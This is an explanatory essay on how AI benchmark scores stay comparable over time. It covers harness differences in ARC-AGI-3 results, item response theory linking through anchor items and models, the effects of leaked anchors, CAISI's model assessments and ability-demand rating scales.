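The paired calculation works just as well if the evaluator retires the 20 tasks after giving them to all of today's models. HELM worked much like this on a larger scale. Each version gave all its models the same test, though no dataset appeared in all three versions.

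Evaluators can also compare old models with new ones if the old models are still available and somebody pays to run them on the new tasks. Baack and colleagues mention these reruns as a drawback of benchmarks that update their questions. If ten new models appear each year, an evaluator who changes the tasks annually and tests every model to date needs 150 runs over five years, compared with 50 if the tasks and conditions are permanent.

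For long tasks, the extra runs may be too expensive. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists 12 runs of one model that cost about $17,000 to $50,000 each and almost $359,000 in total. Testing a few old models on both sets of tasks, as anchors, costs less than testing every old model on both.

The argument for permanent tasks is stronger when people want to track trends, but even then what they need is a stable scale. Keeping every task is the most obvious way to get one, but it isn't enough if the testing conditions change.

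### One benchmark, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. Both scores came from the same semi-private set of games, but the harnesses differed in what the model could remember between moves.

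The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer to preserve the model's reasoning between requests and condense long conversations, so that the model can build on earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
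| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline scores also come from different effort settings. The gap between harnesses is 36 points when both use maximum effort and 45 when both use high effort. The model scored higher in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than it did in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

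As a result, comparisons with older models were misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. TNW had made the same mistake in its own coverage. The comparison made the gain look like 92 points, when it was 55 with both models on the Standard harness.

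OpenAI had complained about the harness before, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In it, two employees describe how the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When they kept the reasoning and summarised long conversations instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. They argue that evaluators should use the settings that customers use.

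OpenAI has an interest in settings that raise its scores, but its explanation is plausible, since a player who forgets its plans after each move will learn a game slowly. ARC Prize also has a good reason to keep the Standard harness. It wants to compare models under one minimal interface, and it believes a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. It now reports both results with separate labels.

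Supporters of fixed tasks can answer that evaluators should fix the harness as well. That would keep scores comparable, but a harness can become outdated just as tasks can. A harness that suits one year's models may lack a feature that the next year's models depend on, and their scores would then understate what people can do with them. Updating the harness avoids this problem, but the new scores are then no longer comparable with the old ones, even if every game stays the same.

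The problem extends beyond games and agents. For HELM, Liang and colleagues found that changing details of the prompt could move the same model's accuracy on the same scenario from 30% to 80%. Two years later, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) noted that developers were reporting MMLU scores with non-standard prompting, which made the scores hard to compare even though the questions were identical.

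IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a project that collects evaluation results from many sources. Scores on nominally identical evaluations can differ by as much as 20 percentage points, and more than two dozen evaluation harnesses exist. In the collected results, model providers disclosed the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, less than 25% of the time, and identified the platform that ran the model only 2% of the time. But when the project's researchers repeated tasks from HELM's leaderboards, their results mostly matched the official ones, so scores can be reproducible if the procedure is public.

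### Conditions for comparable scores

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, set out what two agent scores need to have in common to be comparable. They start with the candidate, which is whatever the evaluator wants to compare, either a language model running inside a standard agent or a complete agent with its own prompts, memory and tools. The evaluator must decide which parts belong to the candidate before deciding what to keep the same.

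The evaluator next decides whether to hold everything outside the candidate fixed or vary these conditions according to a plan to see whether the result still holds. Two scores are directly comparable only if they come from tests designed to answer the same question, with the same rule for what counts as part of the candidate and compatible conditions. Within each condition, the evaluator should also use the same tasks, scoring rule and method of combining results, and treat uncertainty in the same way.

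The requirements depend on the candidate:

| What the evaluator compares | What may differ | What must match |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | The model | Prompts, planning, memory, tools, environment, scoring and budget |
| Complete agents | The model and the agent's own prompts, planning, memory and tool handling | Tasks, environment, scoring, safety rules and limits on resources |
| One candidate under several conditions | The conditions that the evaluator chose to vary | The candidate and everything else |

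Astra's 62.7% belongs in the first row because the Standard harness is the same for all models. The 99.9% is closer to a result for a complete agent, since ARC Prize tested the model with the provider's memory features. A company that will use Astra with those features may reasonably care more about the 99.9%. It should then compare that score with the scores of other developers' models running with their own features, under the same cost limits.

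These rules leave some judgment to the evaluator. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a standard harness may suit some families of models better than others, and that the conditions that count as compatible vary by field. Even scores that meet every condition can be poor evidence of ability if the test has leaked or measures the wrong thing.

The rules allow tasks and harnesses to change between versions. When continuity matters, Zhu and colleagues recommend running some of the same candidates under both versions, with paired tasks where possible. If the candidates' scores shift by roughly the same amount and the ranking stays the same, the maintainers can present the versions as one linked series. If some candidates gain much more than others, as could easily happen when a harness starts to preserve reasoning, the old and new scores belong on separate leaderboards.

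## Can tasks be replaced without losing the scale?

An evaluator who replaces the tasks in a test can still compare new scores with old ones if some items or models, called anchors, appear in both versions. Linking means using the anchors' results to work out how a score on one version translates into a score on the other.

In the earlier example, harder items replaced the original ones in MGSM, and Galleon and Dreadnought each lost ten points. Both models took both versions, which makes them anchors, and their results suggest the new version is ten points harder. A third model that took only the new version and scored 60% would probably have scored about 70% on the old one.

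Adding ten points can't be right everywhere on the scale, because a model that scores 95% on the new version would have scored 105% on the old one. Item response theory avoids this by estimating abilities and difficulties on a scale with no upper or lower limit.

### Common items and common models

One way to link two versions of a test is to keep some of the old items and give them to new models together with the new items. If the new models do better on the kept items than the old models did, they are stronger. The evaluator can also judge how hard the new items are by comparing the new models' scores on them with their scores on the kept items. This works even if nobody can run the old models any more, as long as the evaluator saved the old models' answers to each item and not just an average score for the whole test.

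The other way is to replace every item and run some of the old models on the new version. The evaluator then doesn't have to keep any old items secret, but the old models must still be available.

For computational reasons, *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) splits each of five benchmarks into 6 to 50 subsets and estimates the items' properties separately in each. Every model answered every item, so the shared models link the subsets. Each benchmark had results from 3,467 to 4,680 models, far more than an evaluator will have in common between a new test and last year's.

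### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The two-parameter item response model gives the probability that a model with ability $\theta$ answers an item correctly:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

In Ai2's *Fluid Benchmarking*, an item's difficulty $b$ is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and its discrimination $a$ is how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. If an item has difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, a model with ability 1 has a 73% chance of solving it, and a model with ability 2 has an 88% chance. If the discrimination is 2, these chances rise to 88% and 98%.

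The simpler one-parameter model gives every item the same discrimination. The three-parameter model adds the chance of guessing correctly, which is about 25% for a question with four options.

A program estimates all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together from a table of right and wrong answers. But the answers can't settle where zero is or how large a unit is. If someone doubled every ability and every difficulty and halved every discrimination, all the probabilities would stay the same. Two tests that evaluators calibrate separately are therefore like a Celsius and a Fahrenheit thermometer, and converting between them takes two constants:

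$$\theta_{\text{old}} = A\,\theta_{\text{new}} + B$$

### A worked link

The mean-sigma method finds $A$ and $B$ from the difficulties of the common items. Suppose these anchors have a mean difficulty of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the old scale. A separate calibration with newer models puts the same items at a mean of −0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The items haven't changed, so the differences must come from the scales:

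$$A = \frac{1}{0.8} = 1.25, \qquad B = 0 - 1.25 \times (-0.5) = 0.625$$

A model with an ability of 1.0 on the new scale therefore has an ability of $1.25 \times 1.0 + 0.625 = 1.875$ on the old one.

Difficulties convert in the same way, while discriminations are divided by $A$. A new item with difficulty 0.2 and discrimination 1.25 has difficulty 0.875 and discrimination 1 on the old scale. The conversion doesn't change the model's chance of solving it, which is 73% on both scales.

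With common models, the evaluator can apply the same two formulas to the anchor models' abilities in place of the items' difficulties.

The link is less reliable for models far from the anchors. A model at 1.0 on the new scale is 1.5 units above the anchors' mean of −0.5, so its ability on the old scale is $1.5A$. If $A$ could be anything from 1.15 to 1.35, that ability could be anything from 1.73 to 2.03. A model at 3.0 is 3.5 units above the anchors' mean, and its range is 4.03 to 4.73, more than twice as wide. The newest models, which people most want to place on the scale, tend to be furthest above the old items.

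### What leaked anchors do to the link

Linking through common items, or anchors, assumes that they are as hard for the new models as for the old ones. Contamination breaks this assumption. Suppose the new models trained on the anchors, which makes each one look 0.4 easier in the new calibration. The evaluator has set the new scale's zero at the new models' average, so the contamination doesn't change their abilities on that scale.

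| | Anchors unseen | Anchors leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors' mean difficulty, old scale | 0 | 0 |
| Anchors' mean difficulty, new scale | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| $A$ | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| $B$ | 0.625 | 1.125 |
| Old-scale ability of a model at 1.0 on the new scale | 1.875 | 2.375 |

The evaluator sees the new models doing unusually well on the old anchor items and concludes that these models are more able. Every new model is then placed 0.5 too high on the old scale, even one that never saw the anchors.

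The new items are also rated 0.5 too hard. If the evaluator uses them as anchors for a third version, the error carries over, and a further leak adds to it. Random errors partly cancel over a series of links, so five independent errors of about 0.1 typically add up to 0.22. But five leaks that each raise the scale by 0.1 raise it by 0.5, which would look like real improvement on a chart of progress.

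An evaluator can often spot a leak that affects only a few anchors, because those anchors become easier relative to the rest. If all the anchors have leaked to a similar extent, none stands out.

Linking through common models avoids part of this problem, since a model can't have trained on items written after its training ended. But the common models may have trained on the old items. If so, their ability estimates on the old scale are too high, and the link carries this error over to every new model's estimate.

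### Fixing the old items' values

In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026) apply fixed parameter calibration, a method from human testing. They start with one dataset, a set of reference models and an item response model. They group items with similar statistical properties and choose the most typical item in each group as an anchor. When they add a new dataset, they estimate its items' parameters while keeping the existing anchors' parameters fixed. This puts the new items directly on the old scale, without a separate step to find $A$ and $B$. A new model then answers only the anchors from each dataset, and they use its answers to predict its accuracy on the full tests.

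Their version allows for several abilities. Each model has a list of abilities $\theta$, each item has a matching list of discriminations $\mathbf{a}_i$, and a number $d_i$ reflects how easy the item is:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{e^{\mathbf{a}_i^\top\theta + d_i}}{1+e^{\mathbf{a}_i^\top\theta + d_i}}$$

They tested the method on 395 models with six datasets from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and on 428 models with MMLU's 57 subjects. They added the datasets one at a time in random order. With 100 anchors per dataset, the predicted accuracy was off by 2 to 3 percentage points on average, and the error didn't grow noticeably as they added datasets. For the six leaderboard datasets, a new model has to answer 600 questions instead of 28,859.

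Habba and colleagues also compared the predicted rankings with those from the full tests. The simplest baseline draws random questions from the new dataset and averages the model's scores on them.

| Anchors or random questions per dataset | Leaderboard, fixed calibration | Leaderboard, random questions | MMLU, fixed calibration | MMLU, random questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | – | – | 0.72 | 0.68 |
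| 25 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 50 | – | – | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 200 | 0.97 | 0.96 | – | – |

The figures are rank correlations. The advantage over random questions is modest on the leaderboard datasets, and on MMLU it disappears at 25 questions. The last MMLU row is an easy test, because some subjects have only 100 questions, so their 100 anchors include every question. But random questions alone can't put models tested on different datasets on one scale.

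The method needs many reference models. On the leaderboard datasets, results were unstable with 25 models and predictions became reliable only with roughly 100, though 25 were enough on MMLU.

The experiment simulated the passing of time by ordering the datasets, and every model came from the same two collections of results. It therefore provides little evidence about what happens when next year's models are much stronger than the reference models. It also didn't test what happens when anchors leak. The method keeps a leaked anchor's old difficulty, so it overestimates the ability and predicted score of a model that has memorised the anchor.

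### A test that changes every quarter

Language exams for people have a similar problem on a larger scale. The Duolingo English Test continually adds automatically generated items, and refitting one statistical model to all the answers collected so far is slow and can exceed available memory. Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, calibrate each quarter's data separately and then link the results.

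The anchors' difficulties are estimates, so $A$ and $B$ are uncertain too, which the worked link above ignores. For each quarter, Jewsbury and colleagues draw many complete sets of item parameters that are plausible given the answers. They find the best $A$ and $B$ for each set and apply them to all the items in that set. After 200 draws, the spread of the converted values includes the uncertainty of the link.

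They first screen the anchors by making a provisional mean-sigma link, removing the 10% of anchors that deviate most from it, and repeating this up to five times. They then find $A$ and $B$ by matching the remaining anchors' whole curves of expected score against ability, limiting the influence of anchors that fit badly. The screening should catch a few leaked items, but it can't catch a leak that shifts all the anchors equally.

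They tested the method on a year of data, with tens of thousands of items and hundreds of thousands of test-takers in each quarter, and compared the results with a single fit to all the data. The two sets of item difficulties correlated at 0.998 and typically differed by 0.129 units. Average abilities in each quarter differed by at most 0.08 units. The method slightly understated the uncertainty, since its standard deviations for the item parameters were on average 2% to 9% smaller than those from the single fit.

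These differences measure how well the shortcut reproduces the full calculation, so a leak that distorted both would not show up in them. AI evaluators also can't copy the method exactly, because it requires different test-takers in each period, and they often run the same models again. No AI evaluator has hundreds of thousands of models to test, either.

### Linking whole benchmarks

Public results often contain only a model's overall score on each benchmark, without its answers to individual items. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore treat a whole benchmark much as item response theory treats an item. Their method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's scale for comparing models from different years. The score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

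$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. A benchmark has a steep slope if its items are similar in difficulty, because models then go from failing most of them to solving most of them within a small range of capability.

On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, the formula predicts scores of 17% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. Even if GPT-4 was never tested on this benchmark, results from other models that were can link it to benchmarks GPT-4 was tested on.

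Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, since such models do little to connect the rest. They fixed the scale's zero and unit by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a sentence-completion test, to 0 and its slope to 1.

The reported $R^2$, the share of the variation in scores that the formula accounts for, averages 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. The formula therefore captures most of the differences between models on these well-covered benchmarks, but leaves an average of 19% to 29% of the variation unexplained.

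Ho and colleagues also checked the scale against an outside measure, the time horizons estimated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model completes half the time. They fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models, then tested it on the rest. The $R^2$ was 0.85, compared with 0.75 when predicting from GPQA-Diamond scores alone and a median of 0.62 across 18 single benchmarks. FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, reached 0.97, but with only about ten models.

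The scale is least certain for the newest benchmarks. Hardly any models score well on them at first, and researchers can tell from a score near zero that a benchmark is much too hard for a model, but not by how much. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks.

The method also estimates all values together, so adding results can change the values for old models. Habba and colleagues fix their anchors to prevent this. The effect may be small in an index with hundreds of scores, but someone comparing values from last year's and this year's editions could mistake a revision for progress.

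### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST (CAISI, 2026) applied item response theory to individual tasks when it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. It fitted the one-parameter model to results from 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks, and controlled the harness and token budget on every benchmark. It gave equal weight to each of five fields, such as mathematics and cybersecurity, and to each benchmark within a field.

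CAISI converted the abilities into points, with 400 points for every tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task.

| Model | Estimated ability, with 95% interval |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 |

GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek, so its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5's chance is about 93%. The method also let CAISI estimate DeepSeek's score on a whole cybersecurity benchmark as 32%, although DeepSeek had attempted only part of it.

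CAISI concluded that DeepSeek performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. The results in DeepSeek's own technical report made the model look similar to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. There is less reason to suspect CAISI's choice of benchmarks than the developer's, because CAISI committed to its suite beforehand and included non-public tasks. But the difference between the two-month and eight-month estimates comes from the choice of benchmarks, and an interval of ±28 points doesn't include that uncertainty.

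Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put another Chinese model on a scale built from 15 benchmarks. Nine appear in its main results table. The other six, including MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, are older benchmarks whose results CAISI still uses in the calculation. Old results can help place models from different years on one scale, as long as enough models or benchmarks connect the old results to the new ones.

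The scale's meaning changed slightly, though. CAISI dropped the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, the only one its earlier table listed under abstract reasoning, and added a benchmark about exploiting software flaws. Both reports also use SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had abandoned because of flawed and leaked problems. GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek by 7 points on that benchmark and by 34 on PortBench, a private programming benchmark. PortBench may separate these models better, but leaked problems could also have narrowed the gap on SWE-bench Verified.

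### How many anchors does a link need?

The preprint *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines whether public results can support forecasts of AI progress. One test covers METR's change from version 1.0 to version 1.1 of its time-horizon measurements. METR published estimates for seven systems under both versions, and Costa fitted a line relating the logarithms of the two sets of estimates.

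Costa estimates a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. The slope would be 1 if the new version had changed every time horizon by the same percentage. At the estimated slope, if one system's time horizon is twice another's on the old version, it would be about 2.3 times the other's on the new one. Time horizons that doubled every 12 months on the old version would double about every 10 months on the new one, for the same models.

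The slope of 1.206 is based on only seven systems, and leaving one out gives a slope between 1.126 and 1.275, depending on which is omitted. Costa also acknowledges that his regression treats the old estimates as exact. Random errors in them would tend to make the slope too low, while errors common to both versions could make it too high. The result is a reason to doubt that a constant correction is enough, but the slope isn't reliable enough to use as a conversion factor.

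Costa's second test compares six models' scores on MMLU and MMLU-Pro. The slope relating the two sets of scores depends on how he expresses them. It is 1.312 with raw percentages, 1.984 with logarithms, and 0.976 with the logit, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The logit slope is close to 1, which looks like a simple shift in difficulty. The logit suits scores bounded by 0% and 100%, and item response models use it. But the 95% interval for its slope runs from 0.793 to 1.159, so the data are also compatible with a considerable change in the unit.

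With so few systems, each test would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of scale only if the slope differed from 1 by about 25% or more. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% change with the same reliability would require 31 common systems for the METR link and 23 for the MMLU link.

These numbers assume that any additional systems would be as noisy and as spread out in ability as the ones he had. A wider spread helps a lot, because two points far apart determine a line more precisely than two close together. If the spread in the METR link doubled, about ten systems would probably be enough. Costa therefore recommends choosing anchors from across the whole previous range of scores and from different model families, rather than whichever models happen to have both results.

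### When item response estimates mislead

Even with well-chosen anchors, the item response estimates may be poor. Exam boards calibrate items on large groups of people, whose abilities are often roughly normally distributed. AI benchmarks have more items and far fewer test-takers, and the models' abilities may cluster, for example if many are variants of the same base model.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, compared four estimation methods from recent benchmark studies. They used simulated answers so that they could check the estimates against known true values. The simulations covered 18,000 conditions, with abilities and item parameters based on six widely used benchmarks. The classical methods could become too slow or demanding to run on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable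 rankings and item parameters when there were few models or the abilities weren't normally distributed.

One of the four is a neural network of the type that *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) introduced, partly because models' abilities don't always follow a normal distribution. Its inclusion in the comparison shows that a method designed for AI benchmarks still needs checking on small sets of models.

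Stanford AIMS Lab is more positive, concluding that one- and two-parameter models fit AI benchmark data well. Both findings can be correct, because a formula may describe the overall pattern of answers well while its estimates for individual items are imprecise. Under the one-parameter model, an item's difficulty estimated from 35 AI systems would have a standard error of 0.34, or about 59 points on CAISI's scale, even if every system's ability were known and each had a 50% chance of answering correctly. With 400 systems, the standard error would be 0.10.

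A model's ability is easier to estimate than an item's difficulty because each model answers hundreds or thousands of items. CAISI's narrow intervals for abilities are therefore plausible even with 35 models. A link between task sets through a handful of common items would be much weaker, because it depends on the difficulties of those few items.

### One number for several abilities

CAISI's scale and the Epoch Capabilities Index both give each model a single ability score. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully capture what a model can do, and say they chose it for simplicity. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, note that earlier research could often explain language models' performance with a small set of abilities, which supports using a few scores per model more than a single one.

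The assumption matters most when the mix of tasks changes. Suppose the old test is half mathematics and half coding, and the new one is all coding. The anchor models are equally good at both, so their abilities are the same on the two tests and the link appears perfect. A new model has an ability of 1.0 in mathematics and 2.0 in coding. Its estimated ability would be about 1.5 on the old test but 2.0 on the new one. Adding more anchors that are equally good at both subjects would not reveal the problem.

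Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than its overall capability predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Adding many coding benchmarks and no image benchmarks to the index would therefore probably raise Claude models relative to Gemini models.

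An evaluator can reduce this risk by replacing coding items with other coding items and linking each field separately, or by reporting several abilities with fixed meanings. Each scale then needs its own anchors.

### Old models that nobody can run

Linking old and new tasks through common models requires access to old models, and developers withdraw commercial models. They may also change a model without renaming it. An evaluator who unknowingly used an improved model as an anchor would attribute its higher scores to easier items. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, which analyses 192 models' answers to more than 5,000 safety questions, includes a way to detect such hidden changes.

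Time horizons are particularly exposed to this. All 26 systems with a METR time horizon in Costa's records are closed, so outsiders can use them only as long as the developer allows. None of the 35 open-weight models in the records, which anyone can download and keep, has a time horizon.

Costa recommends retesting a fixed panel of open-weight models whenever a benchmark changes. Running the panel would cost money, but the models would remain available because evaluators could keep the exact version of each one. CAISI already runs DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models on its own servers.

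Such a panel would be weakest at the top of the scale, because the strongest models are closed and their developers can withdraw them. Evaluators can prepare by saving each model's answer to each item while the model is still available. If they keep some of those items unpublished and include them in the next version of the test, the items can serve as anchors after the model is gone.

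## Could the abilities be fixed and the tasks left free?

Linking keeps a scale going by giving the same items or the same models to two versions of a test. An evaluator can do without shared items or models by writing a permanent description of the abilities that tasks can demand and rating every item against it. New items get ratings on the same scales as the old ones, so the evaluator can replace items freely. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed a detailed version of this approach in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) and published a revised paper under the same title in *Nature* (2026).

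### Rating items by what they demand

The description consists of 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two are atypicality, which is how unlikely the item is to have appeared in textbooks, in tests or on the internet, and volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need. Zhou and colleagues also record how hard the answer is to guess.

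Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high), and a rubric describes every level with three example items. As a rule of thumb, about one person in $10^{l-1}$ can solve an item at level $l$, which means one in ten at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 4. Zhou and colleagues use the same rule for every scale so that level 4 in chemistry is comparable with level 4 in logic.

The rule fits some of Zhou and colleagues' own examples badly. They suggest that the Sally–Anne test may be level 4 for mind modelling. In the test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. Most children can answer correctly by about the age of five, so the share of people who can is far higher than one in a thousand. Zhou and colleagues accept that the scales still need proper calibration. Until that is done, their claim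 that an item at level 4 demands twice as much as one at level 2 has little support.

Rating 16,108 items on 18 scales takes 289,944 judgments, so the researchers had the language model GPT-4o make them. As a check, five of them rated 50 items per scale, with three people per item, and settled their differences by discussion or majority vote. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect and anything above 0.7 usually counts as good. Under the standard formula for six levels, 0.86 corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.9 levels. A single rating can therefore easily be a level off, though some of these errors cancel out over thousands of items.

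### One question, from rating to prediction

A test question might read, "Every A is a B, some Bs are Cs, no C is a D, and every D is an E. What follows about As and Es?" The correct answer is that nothing follows. GPT-4o receives the question with the rubric for one scale, reasons step by step and gives a level, then does the same for the other 17 scales. Zhou and colleagues suggest level 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for mind modelling. This example assumes that none of the other demands is above 3.

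For each scale, the researchers sort the items by level and keep only those whose demands on the other scales are no higher. This question therefore counts only toward a model's logical-reasoning ability, at level 4. The researchers then fit an S-shaped curve to the model's success rates at the different levels of each scale. The model's ability on a scale is the level at which the curve passes 50%, and the 18 abilities together form its profile.

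DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, has a logical-reasoning ability of 4.3. On that scale alone, it has a slightly better than even chance of solving the question. But a question can have high demands on several scales at once. The model's abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning are all between 4.2 and 4.5, and typical problems in the olympiad-level benchmark OlymMATH Hard have demands of around 4 and sometimes 5 on these scales. The model solves only 13.3% of them. Someone who compared abilities and demands one scale at a time would probably have overestimated its success rate.

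An ability depends less on the mix of items than an average score does. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct solved 62% of the 3,785 items that count toward its knowledge of natural sciences, and its ability there is 4.3. Repeating the 699 hardest of these 500 times each would lower the average to below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3 because the success rate at each difficulty level wouldn't change.

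Zhou and colleagues go further and call abilities invariant to the task distribution. But their difficulty curve, like Hernández-Orallo and colleagues', can move when the kind of work changes, if the new items are harder in a way that the rubrics miss. Atypicality ratings can also go out of date, since an item that was rare when GPT-4o rated it may be common online a year after publication.

The ratings can still help evaluators who are replacing tasks, because they could otherwise easily choose new ones by their label. MedCalcBench is supposed to test medical calculation, but Zhou and colleagues found that it mainly tests whether a model can find the relevant details in a text. They counted a benchmark as measuring an ability if its items averaged at least level 2 on that ability's scale, with a standard deviation of at least 1. By this standard, nine of the 14 benchmarks in their comparison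 measured none of the abilities their makers claimed. Other cut-offs are possible, and under these a test made up entirely of level-4 logic problems would fail because its standard deviation would be zero.

### How well do the ratings predict success?

Zhou and colleagues predict whether a model will solve a new item by training a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on that model's earlier successes and failures. The inputs are the item's 18 ratings and how hard its answer is to guess. Because the model's ability profile isn't an input, accurate predictions support the ratings more directly than the profiles.

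They compared this predictor with two others that use the text of the question, a random forest that receives an average of numerical codes for the words and a small Llama model fine-tuned to predict success. The table gives each predictor's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. The averages cover 15 models and give more weight to the more accurate ones.

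| Predictor | New items from known tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Word codes | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

Predictions from the ratings are no better than the fine-tuned Llama's on known tasks, but they worsen less when the researchers hold back whole tasks or benchmarks from training. Their predicted chances of success are also more accurate. On new benchmarks, they are off by an average of 3.7 percentage points, compared with 12.1 for the fine-tuned Llama.

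On new benchmarks, the ratings' AUROC advantage over the fine-tuned Llama is smaller for models with built-in step-by-step reasoning, averaging 0.024 for those six models and 0.082 for the other nine. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15, the two predictors score almost the same, at 0.710 and 0.704. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the decline to a shortage of very hard items, which would matter most for the strongest models. The ratings still give much more accurate probabilities for o1, with an average error of 1.5 points, compared with 9.5 for the fine-tuned Llama.

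The test on "new benchmarks" is also narrower than it sounds, because all 20 benchmarks contain text questions with answers that a language model can check. Zhou and colleagues left out tasks that require long passages or have several valid answers, and dropped about 12% of the remaining items because two grading models didn't clearly agree on them. Those rules would have excluded the firm's customer e-mails. The results are useful because they show that the ratings carry over from some checkable questions to others, but they don't show whether the ratings carry over to the e-mails.

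### Ten domains from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also fixes abilities instead of tasks, but uses them to define artificial general intelligence (AGI). An AI system qualifies if it matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities based on more than a century of research into which test results correlate. Each of ten domains contributes up to 10 percentage points to a system's total score.

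| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Each domain has narrower parts. In general knowledge, for example, common sense, science, social science, history and culture are worth two points each. Hendrycks and colleagues say their definition specifies a large collection of tasks that anyone can assess by hand, rather than a dataset or an automatic test. Testers can add the best evaluations available at the time.

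The obvious objection is that this scheme still has a permanent core, because it defines general intelligence by ten fixed domains, even though the questions within them may change. Anyone who rejects the idea that one real capacity called intelligence explains a system's successes can reject the domains for the same reason. The scheme also provides no way to link scores from different questions in the same domain, which is needed to track progress over time.

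Fixing the domains does have one advantage. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out, nobody can narrow the list after seeing a system's results without openly revising it, so a system can't pass by excelling in a few convenient areas. But the paper also notes that the definition's breadth comes from covering several domains, not from requiring a system to cope with new conditions. And although the theory behind the domains predates the dispute about AGI, the adapted tests and the weights came later and were made for AI.

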